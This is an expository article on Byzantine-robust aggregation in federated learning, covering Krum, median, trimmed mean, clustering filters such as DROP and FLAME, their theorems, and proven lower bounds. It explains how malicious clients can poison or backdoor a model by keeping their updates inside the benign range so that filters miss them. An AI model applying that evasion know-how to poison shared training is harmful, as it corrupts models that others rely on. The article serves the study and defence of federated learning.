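# Can malicious updates be told apart from benign ones? The separability assumption in robust federated learning

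## Federated learning, robust aggregation and the separability assumption

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. The usual example is phones that learn to predict the next word of a message, and another is hospitals that train a shared model on their own scans. Each participant uses its own data to compute numerical corrections to the model and sends only these to a central server, which merges them into a single correction. Because the server cannot check a correction against the data behind it, a participant who wants to spoil the model can send any numbers.

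Robust aggregation means merging participants' updates in a way that limits the effect of a few harmful ones. Researchers usually expect these methods to work because they assume harmful updates look different from honest ones. This assumption is most plausible when all the honest participants hold similar data, and in practice they often do not.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, Federated Averaging. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the participants, called clients. Each selected client trains the model by gradient descent on its own data, for one or more passes, and sends back the result. The server averages these models, giving more weight to clients with more data, and uses the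 average as the model for the next round. In their next-word prediction experiment, 200 of more than 500,000 clients took part in each round.

The vector a client sends is its update. It may be a gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the client's error rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way) or the change in parameters after several steps. Either way, it has one coordinate for each model parameter, and the model in the next-word experiment had almost five million.

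Federated learning is meant to keep clients' data from the server, so a defence that requires seeing the data defeats its purpose. Even the updates can reveal private information. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that common language models have parameters tied to single words, whose gradient is nonzero only if the client typed that word. Anyone who can read the update can therefore tell which words the client typed. In their remedy, secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the sum. Every robust method described below compares clients' updates, which a server running the basic form of this protocol cannot do.

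A benign client follows the training procedure, even if its data is unusual. A malicious client can send any vector and may know what the others are sending. The usual term in the theoretical literature is "Byzantine", which also covers clients that are merely broken. Below, n is the number of clients in a round, f is the number of those that are malicious, and δ = f/n.

With equal weights, the plain average of the updates x₁, …, xₙ is

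mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and a single malicious client controls it completely. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this in one line. For any target vector U, the last client can send nU minus the sum of the other updates, and the mean is then exactly U. The same holds for any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights. Hitting U exactly takes knowledge of the other updates, but merely wrecking the model takes only a long enough vector. The server could give the offending client a weight of zero, as Blanchard and colleagues remark, if it had some means of telling which client that was.

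### Heterogeneous data

Updates from honest clients also differ from one another, for two reasons. First, a client usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of its examples, and another batch would have given a slightly different gradient. Second, clients hold different data. A phone, for example, holds one person's messages, and that person writes differently from the population as a whole.

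McMahan and colleagues tested averaging in an extreme case. They sorted MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, by digit, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients had examples of only two digits. A benign client that holds only threes and eights computes a gradient that improves the model on those digits, and this vector may have little in common with the one from a benign client that holds ones and sevens. Data of this kind is called heterogeneous, or non-IID (short for "not independent and identically distributed"). Plain averaging still works on it but takes more rounds. With the same settings, a small image-recognition network reached 99 percent accuracy in 20 rounds when the clients held random samples of all the digits, and in 229 rounds when most of them held only two digits.

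Many later experiments control heterogeneity by dividing a dataset's classes among the clients in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The smaller the distribution's parameter α, the more uneven the division. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses α = 0.1 in its tests, a setting at which a client may see only some of the classes.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) bounds the two sources of disagreement separately. It uses σ² to bound the variance that sampling causes within a client. It uses ζ² to bound heterogeneity, measured as the average squared distance between a benign client's true gradient, taken over all its data, and the mean of the benign clients' true gradients. The distinction matters because larger batches reduce σ² but not ζ². Below, "spread" means how far the benign updates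 lie from their own mean, whichever source causes it.

### Rules that resist extreme values

An aggregation rule is the function by which the server turns n updates into one. The simplest robust rules come from classical statistics and treat each coordinate on its own. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two of them. The coordinate-wise median takes, for each coordinate k, the middle one of the n values that the clients sent:

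medianₖ = the median of x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, …, xₙₖ

The trimmed mean sorts the n values in coordinate k, deletes a fixed number at each end and averages the rest. If the server deletes f at each end,

trimmed meanₖ = (sum of the n − 2f values that remain) / (n − 2f)

Some authors use a variant that keeps the values nearest to the median instead of cutting equally from both ends.

The geometric median works on whole vectors. It is the point z that minimises the sum of the distances to all the updates,

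‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances, and squaring gives a remote vector a very large say. Without the squares, a vector a million units away pulls no harder than one nearby. There is no closed formula for z, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it with an iterative procedure, the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm.

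Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks out one client's update and discards the others. An obvious way to pick would be to take the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the rest. This fails against two malicious clients who collude, since one very remote vector shifts the centre of the whole set, and a second malicious vector lying at the shifted centre then has the smallest sum. Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. Each update gets the score

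score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ

and the rule returns the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Bulyan, a later combination, applies Krum repeatedly to select a subset and then takes a trimmed mean of that subset, coordinate by coordinate.

### Filters that drop the smaller group

Other defences sort the clients into groups and remove one group before averaging. Shen and colleagues proposed an early version in 2016. According to *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the server splits the values of each parameter into two clusters and discards the smaller one if their centres are further apart than some threshold.

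In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) cluster whole updates. Each update starts as its own cluster, and the server repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, until two remain. It treats the larger cluster as benign. They reason that benign clients share a training objective, so their updates end up together, while malicious updates deviate and form separate, smaller clusters.

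Dropping the smaller group also assumes that malicious clients are a minority in every round, which random selection does not guarantee. Syros and colleagues estimate that if 40 percent of clients are malicious and the server draws 20 at a time, malicious clients will be the majority in about a third of the rounds. This estimate is too high. The binomial distribution they use gives a 24 percent chance of drawing ten or more malicious clients, and a 13 percent chance of drawing the eleven or more needed for a majority. Still, one round in eight is frequent enough to matter over a long training run, and DROP addresses this by keeping a penalty score for each client across rounds.

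In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) argue against fixing the number of clusters in advance when defending against backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave on inputs of the attacker's choosing while its overall accuracy stays normal. If the malicious clients plant as many different backdoors as there are clusters, at least one backdoored update can end up in a cluster with benign ones. FLAME therefore finds the number of clusters from the density of the points and removes updates that point at a large angle to the majority. During an initial trusted phase, *GShield* (2025) similarly takes the dominant dense cluster to be benign and fits a normal distribution to its similarity scores as a baseline for later updates.

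### Two premises

These filters all assume that malicious updates lie clearly apart from benign ones, so that a server can recognise them from the vectors alone. This can be called the separability assumption. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) states it explicitly for rules that repeatedly lower the weight of clients far from the current aggregate. Such rules assume that "malicious updates lie farther away from the mean compared with the benign updates", and that there are fewer malicious updates than benign ones. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same assumption to Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, which it says filter out anomalies "assuming that poisoned updates deviate significantly from benign ones".

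The separability assumption is plausible because an attacker has to change the model, and the change has to show up somewhere in the update. Nguyen and colleagues explain that training heavily on a backdoor task can turn a client's update in an unusual direction, while scaling the update up to survive averaging makes it unusually long. But they also describe backdoored updates that differ little from benign ones in angle or length, because the attacker can limit both. They conclude that no server can be sure of detecting every malicious update. FLAME's filter targets only those with a large effect, and the server then shortens overlong updates and adds random noise to counter the malicious updates that remain.

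That fallback relies on a different premise, the bounded-harm claim: a malicious update that lies among the benign ones can do little damage. If this is true, a defence doesn't need to recognise malicious updates. Under this claim, an attacker's update either stands out, and the rule discards or outvotes it, or blends in and hardly matters. Baruch and colleagues found this belief throughout the defences they surveyed, all of which, they wrote, assumed that an attacker must make large changes to at least some parameters. They attributed the belief's appeal to the fact that gradient descent tolerates a little random noise and may even benefit from it. The analogy is loose, because random noise averages out over many rounds and a deliberate push in one direction does not.

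Zhang and colleagues' attribution fairly describes the intuition behind Krum and the trimmed mean, but it is less fair to the people who analysed them. Yin and colleagues wrote in their introduction that malicious machines which send only moderate values are hard to detect and can still cause a significant loss of performance. Blanchard and colleagues allowed for the possibility that Krum selects a malicious update, and most of their proof deals with that case. They compare the argument to a fact about the median. If more than half of a set of numbers are benign, the median either equals a benign number or lies between two of them, whoever supplied it. Likewise, Krum can select a malicious update only if that update's score is no higher than that of any benign update, which keeps it within a distance of the true gradient that depends only on distances between benign updates. The proof has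 other conditions, but it does not require Krum to identify which updates are malicious.

Karimireddy and colleagues turn the bounded-harm claim into a definition. Let ρ² be a bound on the expected squared distance between any two benign updates. A rule counts as robust, in their sense, if its output satisfies

expected ‖output − mean of the benign updates‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

for some constant c, up to some maximum malicious fraction below one half. The position of the malicious updates does not appear in the formula. If all the benign updates are equal, ρ² is zero and the rule must return their common value exactly. As the benign updates move apart, the permitted error grows with them, and at some point "little damage" stops being a good description of it.

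### Nine clients

In a one-coordinate example, seven benign clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with mean 1.0, and two malicious clients each send −50. The plain mean of the nine values is −10.3. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end removes both malicious values, along with 1.1 and 1.2, and gives 0.94. The separability assumption clearly holds here because the malicious values are far from all the benign ones.

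Suppose the malicious clients send 0.8 instead, a value that one of the benign clients also sent. Separability then fails completely, because nobody can tell which of the three clients at 0.8 is honest. But the trimmed mean is again 0.94, and the bounded-harm claim still holds.

Now suppose the benign clients hold very different data and send −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is still 1.0. Both malicious clients send −5, again matching an honest client's value. The trimmed mean drops two of the three −5s, along with the 5 and the 7, and averages the remaining −5, −3, −1, 1 and 3 to get −1.0.

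| Benign values | Malicious values | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | −50, −50 | −10.3 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| −5 to 7 | −5, −5 | −0.33 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

In one dimension the geometric median equals the median, so it also gives −1.0 in the last row. Krum returns −3, the value of a benign client that is far from typical, because the two malicious values nearby make that neighbourhood more crowded. The plain mean, at −0.33, is closer to the right answer than any of the robust rules. The two tightest clusters of the nine values are {−5, −5, −5, −3, −1} and {1, 3, 5, 7}. A filter that drops the smaller cluster would remove four benign clients, keep both malicious ones and return −3.8.

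When the malicious clients push downwards, the lowest they can bring the trimmed mean is the average of the n − 2f lowest benign values. They achieve this by sending any value at or below the lowest benign one. In the last row, −5 therefore does as much harm as −50 would, so an attacker loses nothing by staying inside the benign range. The worst-case shift depends only on the benign values and grows with their spread. In both cases it is half their standard deviation, which gives 0.06 in the narrow case (standard deviation 0.12) and 2.0 in the wide one (standard deviation 4).

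How much a given shift matters depends on the size of the benign mean. If that mean were 10, with the same wide spread, the trimmed mean would be 8, and training would continue in the right direction but a little more slowly. When the benign mean is 1, the same shift flips the sign, and the server moves the model the wrong way in that coordinate.

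## What the guarantees for Krum and trimmed mean require

In the nine-client example, Krum and the trimmed mean gave updates in the wrong direction once the benign values were widely spread. The theorems behind these rules exclude such cases by limiting the spread of the benign updates. In the original theorem for Krum, with 20 clients of which 4 are malicious, the random noise in a benign update must be less than about a tenth as long as the true gradient. The theorems put no condition on where the malicious updates lie, so they do not assume separability.

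### The theorem for Krum

Blanchard and colleagues begin by defining what a rule has to achieve. Let g be the true gradient. The output, averaged over the randomness in the data, must satisfy

⟨expected output, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin a) · ‖g‖² > 0

for some angle a below 90 degrees. The expected output then has a positive component along g, and a small step against it reduces the model's error. A second, more technical requirement limits the size of the output by tying its second, third and fourth moments to those of a benign update.

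Their Proposition 1 proves that Krum meets both requirements under three conditions:

- The benign updates are independent draws from one distribution with mean g.
- The number of clients n is greater than 2f + 2.
- η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖.

Here d is the number of model parameters and σ is the noise in a single coordinate, so √d · σ is the typical length of the noise in one benign update. The factor η depends only on the numbers of clients:

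η(n, f)² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

The sine of the angle a equals η√d·σ / ‖g‖. As the noise approaches its limit, the guaranteed progress per step falls toward zero. None of the three conditions restricts what the malicious clients send.

The first condition holds when every client samples from the same pool. It rules out heterogeneous data, because when clients have different true gradients, no single g is the mean of every client's update. Blanchard and colleagues list "biases in the way the data samples are distributed among the processes" among the practical causes of Byzantine failure. On that reading, a benign client with unusual data counts as one of the f faulty clients and uses up part of the tolerance meant for attackers.

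### When Krum selects a malicious update

The easy half of the proof covers rounds in which Krum selects a benign update. The expected squared distance between two benign updates is 2dσ², so the selected update is near the average of its benign neighbours.

An example with n = 20 and f = 4 illustrates the harder half of the proof. Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the 14 nearest others, ignoring the 5 farthest. If a malicious update B has the lowest score, at least 11 of its 14 neighbours are benign, because there are only three other malicious updates (the proof uses the weaker bound n − 2f − 2 = 10). If B were far from the benign updates, its score would therefore contain at least 11 large terms.

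Krum chose B, however, so B's score is no higher than that of any benign update x. The benign neighbours of x contribute distances between benign updates. Each malicious neighbour, wherever it lies, adds no more to x's score than some benign update would. The score leaves out the five updates farthest from x, and only four clients are malicious, so at least one omitted update is benign and at least as far from x as every neighbour. Distances between benign updates therefore limit x's score, and B's score has the same limit.

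This explains why Krum counts n − f − 2 neighbours: each update then ignores f + 1 others, one more than the number of malicious clients. Adding up the cases gives

‖expected output − g‖² ≤ η² · d · σ²

and the third condition makes this distance smaller than the length of g, so the expected output cannot point backwards.

### How much noise the theorem allows

For n = 20 and f = 4, η is 9.55, so the noise must be less than 10.5 percent as long as the true gradient. Averaging over a batch of b examples divides σ by √b. If the noise from a single example is as long as the gradient itself, the condition holds once b exceeds η², which is about 91.

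| Clients n | Malicious f | η | Noise must stay below this share of ‖g‖ | Batch must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6.3 | 16% | 40 |
| 20 | 4 | 9.55 | 10.5% | 91 |
| 20 | 8 | 28.4 | 3.5% | 808 |
| 100 | 20 | 36.1 | 2.8% | 1,303 |

With the malicious fraction fixed at a fifth, going from 20 clients to 100 makes the condition harder to meet, although one would expect more data to make it easier. This is partly due to the method of proof. Because Krum's choice depends on all the updates at once, the proof adds up a worst case for every client whose update Krum might choose, which is why η is 6.3 even with no malicious clients. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would be enough.

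In the nine-client example, the narrow set of benign values meets the condition and the wide set does not. For n = 9 and f = 2, η is 6.06. If the benign values are treated as draws around a true gradient of 1, the narrow set gives 6.06 × 0.12 ≈ 0.72, which is below 1, and the wide set gives about 24. The measurements described later show how real updates compare.

Even a run that starts well inside the limit eventually violates the third condition, because the true gradient tends to zero near a minimum while the sampling noise usually does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence result to mean that training reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most η√d·σ. They write that malicious clients can exploit the noise in that region to bias the server's choice.

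Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, call this requirement "vanishing variance" and criticise it as one that even Gaussian noise does not satisfy. Their remedy changes what the clients send. Each benign client keeps a running average of its gradients,

new average = β · old average + (1 − β) · current gradient

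and sends this average, known as momentum. The benign averages move towards one another as training proceeds, leaving malicious clients less room. With β = 0.9 and a model that barely moves, the noise variance falls to a nineteenth, as it would with a batch 19 times larger. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove convergence for several standard rules, including a variant of Krum, whenever fewer than half the clients are malicious, without requiring the noise to vanish. Their clients all sample from one distribution, though. Averaging over time does nothing about differences between clients' data.

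### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

The analysis by Yin and colleagues also gives every client data from one distribution. Each client holds N examples and keeps them throughout training. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is of the order of

median: δ/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N

trimmed mean: δ/√N + 1/√(nN)

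leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on dimension. The quantity 1/√N measures how much one client's gradient varies when it averages over N examples, so the first term is the malicious fraction times the benign spread. This is the bounded-harm claim as a formula. The second term is the ordinary statistical error from having nN examples in all. The third arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean.

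With 1,000 clients, 100 examples each and a tenth of the clients malicious, the three terms are 0.01, 0.003 and 0.01. With ten times as many clients, the second term falls to 0.001 and the others don't change. Only more data per client reduces the harm that attackers can do. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the first two terms. The next section discusses results of this kind.

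The rates depend on how often benign gradients take extreme values. For the median, Yin and colleagues assume bounded variance and a bounded third moment relative to that variance. For the trimmed mean, they make the stronger assumption that each gradient coordinate is sub-exponential, meaning the probability of a large deviation falls off at least exponentially. This stronger assumption allows the trimmed mean's rate to omit the 1/N term.

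According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error's proportionality to δ also depends on these assumptions. If one knows only that the covariance is bounded, the best achievable error grows with √δ. At a malicious fraction of 10 percent, this raises the factor from 0.1 to 0.32.

### A bound for any set of vectors

A later definition dispenses with probability altogether. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, start from the reverse of the separability assumption: under heterogeneous data, "a Byzantine machine can hardly be distinguished from a non-Byzantine outlier". They call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for every choice of n vectors and every subset S containing n − f of them,

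‖output − mean of S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − mean of S‖² over the members of S)

The benign clients form one such subset. The rule cannot determine which one, so the bound has to hold for all of them. For the benign subset, the right-hand side is κ times the squared spread of its updates, wherever the other f vectors lie.

The proof for the trimmed mean can be followed in one coordinate. The rule deletes f values at each end. If q of the at most f malicious values survive, at most f − q were deleted, so the rule must have deleted at least q benign values at each end. Each surviving malicious value can then be paired with a deleted benign value that is at least as far from the benign mean, so it pulls the trimmed mean no further from the benign mean than that benign value could have.

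For Krum, Allouah and colleagues analyse a slight variant that ignores f updates instead of f + 1. Take 20 clients and 4 malicious ones again. Krum's winner has a low total squared distance to its 16 nearest updates, counting itself. Any 16 of 20 updates share at least 12 with the 16 benign ones, so the winner lies close to at least a dozen benign updates. The resulting coefficient is

κ = 6 · (1 + f / (n − 2f))

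which is 8 in this case. The output may then lie up to √8 ≈ 2.8 spreads from the benign mean. To be certain that it does not point backwards, the spread must be below 1/2.8, or 35 percent, of the benign mean's length. The 2017 theorem allowed 10.5 percent, though it measured the error from the true gradient and not from the benign mean.

Multi-Krum, which is more popular than Krum, went without such a proof for much longer. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved the first robustness bound for Multi-Krum and tightened the one for Krum. The table gives the proved upper bounds for 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, with Multi-Krum averaging the 16 updates with the lowest scores.

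| Rule | Upper bound on κ | Permitted error, in spreads | Spread must stay below this share of the benign mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (Allouah and colleagues) | 8.00 | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| Krum (Bareilles and colleagues) | 7.77 | 2.79 | 0.36 |
| Median, geometric median | 7.11 | 2.67 | 0.38 |
| Multi-Krum | 4.43 | 2.11 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 1.63 | 0.61 |

These are upper bounds, and tighter ones could change the order of the rules. Bareilles and colleagues also prove that κ is at least 1.29 for Krum and at least 1.33 for Multi-Krum in this setting. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the theory does not yet prove that Multi-Krum is more robust, although practitioners prefer it and it mostly does better in experiments.

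In the example behind Krum's floor, nine benign clients send 1 and seven send 0, so the benign mean is 0.56. Four malicious clients also send 0, which makes 0 the more common value, eleven to nine, and Krum returns 0. The example has no outliers, since the malicious updates are identical to those from seven benign clients.

When clients compute full gradients on heterogeneous data, Allouah and colleagues show that T rounds of robust gradient descent find a model whose squared gradient is at most

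4κζ² + (a term that shrinks like 1/T)

The second term disappears with enough training, but the first remains. With identical data, ζ is zero, and any rule with a finite κ eventually reaches a stationary point. With heterogeneous data, Krum's κ of 8 means the gradient can still be as long as 5.7ζ, however long training lasts.

Krum's coefficient also stays near 6 when very few clients are malicious, because the rule returns a single client's update. Allouah and colleagues fix this with nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server first replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, itself included. They prove that the new coefficient is at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). With one malicious client in 100, this lowers Krum's bound from 6.1 to 0.57. With 4 in 20, the formula gives 18, which is worse than the bound without mixing, so the proved benefit applies only when a small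 fraction of clients is malicious.

### Models with many parameters

All these bounds measure spread over the whole vector, which can hide a large deviation in a single coordinate. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, point out that a distance cannot distinguish many small disagreements from one large one. If benign updates vary by s in each of d coordinates, a typical one lies about s√d from the benign mean. A vector that matches the mean everywhere except in one coordinate, where it is off by s√d, is just as far away. The next-word model from the previous section has nearly five million parameters, so √d is about 2,200. Krum could therefore accept an update in which a single parameter differs from the benign mean by roughly two thousand times its normal variation.

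Such an update is easy to spot in the right coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose Bulyan, which uses Krum to select n − 2f updates and then, in each coordinate, averages the n − 4f values nearest to the median of those selected. They prove that this reduces the attacker's leeway in a coordinate from the order of √d to the order of 1/√d, which is also the scale of ordinary benign variation in one coordinate if the total length of the noise is held fixed. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates just under a quarter of clients being malicious, while Krum tolerates just under half. With 20 clients and f = 4, Bulyan averages only four values per coordinate.

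Checking each coordinate separately has its own weakness, because small errors add up across coordinates. If an attacker shifts each of d coordinates by the same modest amount, the total shift is √d times as large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* quantifies this effect, using σ² for the largest variance in any single direction. Without further assumptions about the benign gradients, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean have an unavoidable error of order σ√(δd), while the best estimators achieve σ√δ. Those estimators examine directions that mix many coordinates, which requires a lot of computation when d is in the millions.

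This is consistent with the table, where the trimmed mean has the best coefficient and d does not appear, because the bounds there are measured in units of total spread. Total spread itself grows with √d when every coordinate varies by the same amount, so the bounds still depend on d implicitly.

Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median runs into dimension more abruptly. One of its conditions requires

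√( d · log(…) / (n(1 − δ)) )

to be less than one half, where the logarithm is well above 1 in any realistic setting. The number of clients must therefore exceed four times the number of parameters. For the next-word model that means some 20 million clients in each round, and the actual experiment used 200. The theorem describes small statistical models. Its use as a justification for robust deep learning is an extrapolation.

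### Skewed and two-peaked noise

A robust rule can also fail when all clients are benign. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives three examples in which the clients sample from the same distribution.

In the first, each of an odd number of clients sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but Krum and the median return +1 or −1 because one of the two values is always in the majority. Adding clients does not help. The error is as large as the standard deviation of the data. (f, κ)-robustness permits an error of this size, so its guarantee is weak when the mean is small compared with the standard deviation.

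In the second, the noise has one peak and a long tail, with density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1, mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. The median is 1.26. A trimmed mean that cuts a fifth of the values at each end gives 1.30 in a large sample, and Krum set to tolerate a fifth of clients being malicious gives about 1.23. All three estimates are too low because the rules discount the tail, which here contributes to the true mean. While the true gradient is this large, the bias only slows training. If the same distribution is shifted so that its mean is zero, as at the optimum, the median is −0.24, and the server moves the model away from the best solution.

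The third example uses MNIST images with very unequal classes. Half the data belongs to one digit, a quarter to another, and so on. Gradients from images of the same digit lie close together, so Krum, the median and the geometric median keep selecting gradients from the two most common digits, and the model learns only those two. The benign updates that look like outliers are the only source of information about the other eight digits.

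Karimireddy and colleagues build on these examples to prove that, on some simple convex problems with bounded variance, plain averaging converges but the median, the geometric median and Krum do not, for any number of clients. They say the rules should be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian, hence symmetric and single-peaked, and the middle of the distribution is close to its mean. They warn about small batches, imbalanced classes and language data, two of which are typical of phones that learn to predict text.

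### Noise added for privacy

Some systems add noise on purpose. In the local form of differential privacy, each client shortens its update to some maximum length C and then adds Gaussian noise of size z·C to every coordinate before sending it, so that the server cannot infer much about any one person's data. Over d coordinates the noise has a length of about z·C·√d. The mean of the shortened updates has a length of at most C, so Krum's condition can hold only if

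η · z · √d < 1

With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, and five million parameters, z must be below 0.00005, but hiding a client's whole update takes a z of the order of 1. The limits in the table of κ values are three to six times looser than the original theorem's, which is far too little to close the gap. Protecting single examples within a client's data takes less noise, because the noise can shrink in proportion to the batch size, but at z = 1 each client would still need more than 21,000 examples in every round to meet the condition.

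This noise affects plain averaging less, because it is independent between clients and largely cancels in the average. But it makes malicious updates much harder for a robust rule to distinguish from benign ones. If the server adds the noise after aggregation, as FLAME does, Krum's inputs don't contain it, but clients must trust the server with their unprotected updates.

### An unknown number of malicious clients

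Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean all need a value for f, which the server has to guess. For the trimmed mean, guessing too low can badly distort the result. Suppose the client that sent 0.8 in the narrow nine-client example also turns malicious, and all three malicious clients send −50. A trimmed mean that still deletes two values at each end keeps one −50 and returns −9.2. The median, which doesn't need f, returns 1.0.

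Overestimating the share of malicious clients is safer than underestimating it, but it weakens the guarantee. In Yin and colleagues' bound for the trimmed mean, the error grows with the share β of values that the server deletes at each end, whether or not that many clients are malicious, and it grows faster as β approaches one half. If 5 percent of clients are malicious and the server deletes 40 percent of values at each end instead of 5 percent, the term for malicious influence becomes 36 times as large.

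Random client selection makes f even harder to guess. Suppose a fifth of a large population is malicious and the server draws 20 clients per round. The expected number of malicious clients is 4, but the binomial distribution gives more than 4 in 37 percent of rounds. To keep the chance of drawing more than f malicious clients near 1 percent per round, the server has to set f = 8, which is too many for Bulyan, whose limit with 20 clients is 4. Krum's theorem allows at most 8, but η then rises to 28.4, and the noise in each benign update must be shorter than 3.5 percent of the true gradient's length.

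## Limits proved for every aggregation rule

A better rule or a sharper proof could shrink the error bounds in the previous section, but some error will remain whatever rule the server uses. Proofs of this limit describe two situations in which the server receives exactly the same numbers but the correct answers differ.

### Identical reports

Suppose ten clients each report one number. Eight send 0 and two send c. In the rare-data case, all ten are honest and the two that send c hold unusual data, so the true mean is 0.2c. In the attack case, those two are malicious, and the mean of the eight honest clients is 0.

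The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule returns the same output z. The distances from z to 0 and from z to 0.2c add up to at least 0.2c, so z is off by at least 0.1c in at least one case. Choosing z = 0.1c minimizes the larger of the two errors, but z is then off by 0.1c in both cases.

Any of the clustering filters described earlier would correctly separate the two clients that send c from the other eight. In the attack case, the separability assumption holds perfectly. But the two clients lie just as far from the rest when they are honest, so separating them doesn't show whether they are malicious. A filter works only if malicious updates lie apart and benign updates stay together, and heterogeneous data violates the second condition.

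The definition of (f, κ)-robustness resolves the dilemma by requiring the output that is correct in the attack case. With f = 2, the bound must hold for the eight clients that sent 0. Their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. The bound must also hold for the two clients at c together with six of those at 0. That group has mean 0.25c and variance 0.1875c², so an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625c², a third of the variance. Therefore κ must be at least 1/3. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove the general result that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for any rule.

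With 4 malicious clients among 20, this minimum is again 1/3, so even an ideal rule may be off by 0.58 spreads. The trimmed mean's proved bound was 1.63 spreads. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) describes a relative of centred clipping (a rule that shortens updates far from a reference point) with κ = 2f/(n − 3f). Here κ = 1, which limits the error to one spread. Future rules can improve on this bound by a factor of at most 1.7.

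### The bound for a whole training run

Karimireddy and colleagues show, in their paper on heterogeneous datasets, that later rounds may not correct an error made in one round. Their proof turns the ten reports into a training problem with a single parameter x. Eight clients have the loss μx²/2, where μ is the curvature, and the gradient μx. The other two have the loss μx²/2 − cx and the gradient μx − c.

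In the rare-data case, the best model is x = 0.2c/μ. In the attack case, it is x = 0, and the two malicious clients send exactly the gradients that honest clients with the rare data would send. The server therefore receives the same gradients in both cases and cannot distinguish them, even if it requests gradients at any x, any number of times. In at least one case, its final model is at least 0.1c/μ from the optimum, and the gradient of the honest clients' average loss at that model has magnitude at least 0.1c.

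To keep the variance between honest gradients within ζ², the proof sets c = ζ/√δ. For any malicious fraction δ, at least one of the two cases then gives

squared gradient at the final model ≥ δζ²/4

loss above the minimum ≥ δζ²/(8μ)

The published proof has 4 where the second bound should have 8, an arithmetic error that doesn't change the bound's order. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, the length of the remaining gradient is at least 0.22ζ.

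More rounds don't help because the answers are the same in every round. Larger batches don't help either, because the clients in the proof already send exact gradients. If each client had more data, the two unusual clients would only report c more precisely. Recruiting more clients changes nothing as long as δ stays the same.

Information from outside the updates could help. A server with its own clean dataset could check whether the unusual updates improve the model on real examples, provided the dataset includes examples of the rare kind. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, note that some methods score clients this way, but such a dataset is often unavailable.

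### The breakdown point

The bound above assumes that the variance between honest clients' gradients is at most ζ² for every possible model. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression. In their example, two honest clients each hold one data point, and their gradients at parameter θ are θ and 0. The variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from zero.

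They therefore use a more flexible condition, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. If gᵢ is the true gradient of benign client i and ḡ is the mean of these gradients, the condition is

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the benign clients ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²

G² limits how much the clients may disagree at the optimum, where ḡ is zero, and B² limits how much more they may disagree far from it. In the least-squares example, ḡ is θ/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 describe the disagreement exactly. Setting B = 0 gives the earlier condition, with G² in place of ζ².

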